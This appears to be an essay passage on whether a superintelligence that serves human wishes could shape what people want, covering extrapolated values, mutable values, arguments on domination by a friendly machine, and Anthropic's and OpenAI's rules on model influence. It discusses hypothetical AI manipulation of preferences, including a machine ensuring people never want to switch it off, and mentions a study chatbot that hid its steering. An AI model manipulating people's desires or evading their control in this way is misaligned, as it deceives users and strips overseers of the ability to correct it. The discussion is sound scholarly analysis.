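Extrapolating what a person would want becomes circular when the superintelligence can shape that person. Suppose that last year it made Nora love slot machines. When it now works out what she would want if she knew more and thought faster, it may conclude that she would want better slot machines. That forecast could be perfectly accurate and still reflect the superintelligence's own earlier interference.

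The machine could start instead from a record of Nora from before it existed. But growing as a person involves more than learning facts, so the machine would still have to decide which experiences to imagine her having. If she spent ten years among musicians, she might approve of the music lesson, and if she spent them among gamblers, she might approve of the slot machines. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to determine how the extrapolation is done. But the present Nora has probably never considered the question, and each imagined Nora may approve of the path that produced her.

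This would matter less if every reasonable path led to the same conclusions. People on many different paths might all conclude that torture is wrong but differ on how to spend an evening, and the machine could then act only on the conclusions they shared. Nobody knows how much they would agree. Forecasting their conclusions would also be extremely difficult, since people's future values will depend partly on what the machines discover and do, and small errors could grow as they do in weather forecasts.

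Even a correct forecast wouldn't entitle the superintelligence to turn Nora into the person it predicted. It could offer her the lesson and let her decide.

### The problem of mutable values

The same difficulty affects whole societies over many generations, and some writers on AI alignment call it the problem of mutable values. People's values come from their genes and their experiences, including upbringing, schooling, religion and entertainment. A superintelligence would affect much of this even without trying to. If its goal were to do what humans want, it could partly choose what they will want.

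One common reason to expect an AI to keep its goal fixed is that it would otherwise stop pursuing what it now wants. That reason wouldn't keep a superintelligence that aims to give people whatever they want from changing their values, because its own goal would stay the same. Similarly, a cook whose job is to serve whatever the guests like still has the same job after persuading them all to like toast.

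The machine's designers could forbid methods that damage people, such as addiction, terror and lies. That would help, but undamaged people brought up in different ways still want very different things, and no upbringing produces "unmodified" human values. The designers could instead preserve the values people held just before superintelligence arrived, but this would make permanent the prejudices of a generation that had never faced most of the choices later technology would bring. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary AI will become steadily more misaligned as society changes if it stays closely tied to users' past preferences.

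Genetic engineering would remove most of the remaining limits on how far values could change. Suppose psychopathy turned out to be largely genetic and doctors could prevent it in newborns. Psychopaths might make up 2% to 4% of the population, and nearly everyone else would probably support the treatment. A few generations later there would be no psychopaths left to object, and the superintelligence would be serving a population whose values differed from those of the people who built it.

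Most of us might welcome that change. But a long series of changes, each popular at the time, could end with descendants who cared about nothing we recognise as good. Preventing this would require a machine to overrule living people for the sake of dead ones, which is close to what Lewis feared from his Conditioners. One suggested compromise is to follow the values people have at the time, but break ties using evolved human instincts and ignore genetic changes to those values that evolution could not have sustained. This would limit the drift, but evolution favoured traits that helped people survive and reproduce, which is a poor test of whether they are good. Under this compromise, the machine might still have to give weight to what the missing psychopaths would have wanted.

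### Domination by a friendly machine

The philosophers Price and Vold, writing for the University of Cambridge, asked whether we would want the result if a machine got all this right and treated people kindly. They argued that powerful machines, to be safe, need to behave better than humans, who easily ignore the suffering of strangers. But such machines might discourage our lapses so skilfully that we wouldn't notice the limits on us, leaving us in a "well-curated moral zoo". They added that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves.

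Robert Sparrow made a stronger objection in 2023, extending the domination argument he had used against the God Machine. He argued that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices whenever it liked.

Sparrow thinks that we could be unfree under a superintelligence even if it consulted us and listened to our reasons. In his view, citizens are free under a government only if they could overthrow it if it failed to convince them, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He also questions whether designers could make it incapable of wanting to harm us, because something with such built-in limits might not be an agent, or genuinely intelligent.

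That last point is weak. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. Luck mainly argues that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God, who could also interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck looks for a difference between the two cases, finds none that helps, and concludes that we shouldn't want to be completely free from domination.

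Luck supports this by imagining a future in which new technologies corrupt people's desires until they set out to destroy or subjugate every alien civilisation. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to let them. Luck thinks the future would clearly be better with one that could act against those interests and stop them. On this view, we should want as much freedom as we can have while still leaving something able to step in when it should. Luck compares this with parenting. Parents' power over their children is a kind of domination, but taking it away entirely would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

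Luck seems right that being dominated could be better than the alternative. But saying so means accepting Sparrow's claim that we would be less free. The comparison with God is also less helpful to someone deciding whether to build such a machine. Hoping that a perfectly good being exists carries no risk, but engineers would have to build their machine before they could be sure it was good. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

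Luck's machine only blocks an atrocity. A machine that could change what people want would make Sparrow's objection more serious, because people who can overthrow a ruler won't do it unless they want to. Such a machine could leave people every legal and technical means of switching it off while making sure they never wanted to use them.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their present models may influence people. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, whose lead authors include Askell and the Joe Carlsmith who replied to Lewis. *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and good arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological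 weaknesses, pursue hidden agendas or create false impressions, even by selectively emphasising true statements. These rules would forbid a model from hiding which way it was pushing people, as the chatbot built by Teng and colleagues did.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. They want this partly because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude can still share its views and say when something is false.

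Anthropic also hopes that where Claude understands ethics better than humans do, it will help them understand it better. This is hard to reconcile with Claude being wary of promoting its views. If Claude did understand ethics better, its caution would sometimes leave people with mistakes it could have corrected, but if it only seemed to, promoting its views would spread the same mistake to millions of people. Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude might not always behave as the document describes.

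OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, says OpenAI wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions. The models were to avoid steering users with an agenda, while still clarifying assumptions and giving critical feedback where appropriate.

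Some members of the public want similar limits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others expected the AI to be biased, though they disagreed about whether the bias would be left-wing, right-wing or Western.

The companies' rules mostly govern how a model may influence people, not what people should end up wanting. That may be enough for a model that can't predict the effects of its answers well. But suppose Nora asks a superintelligence how to spend her evenings. It might foresee that one answer would lead her to chamber music and another would send her back to her friends, though both are equally honest and balanced. Neither answer would break the rules against tricking her, so the rules wouldn't determine which one it should give.
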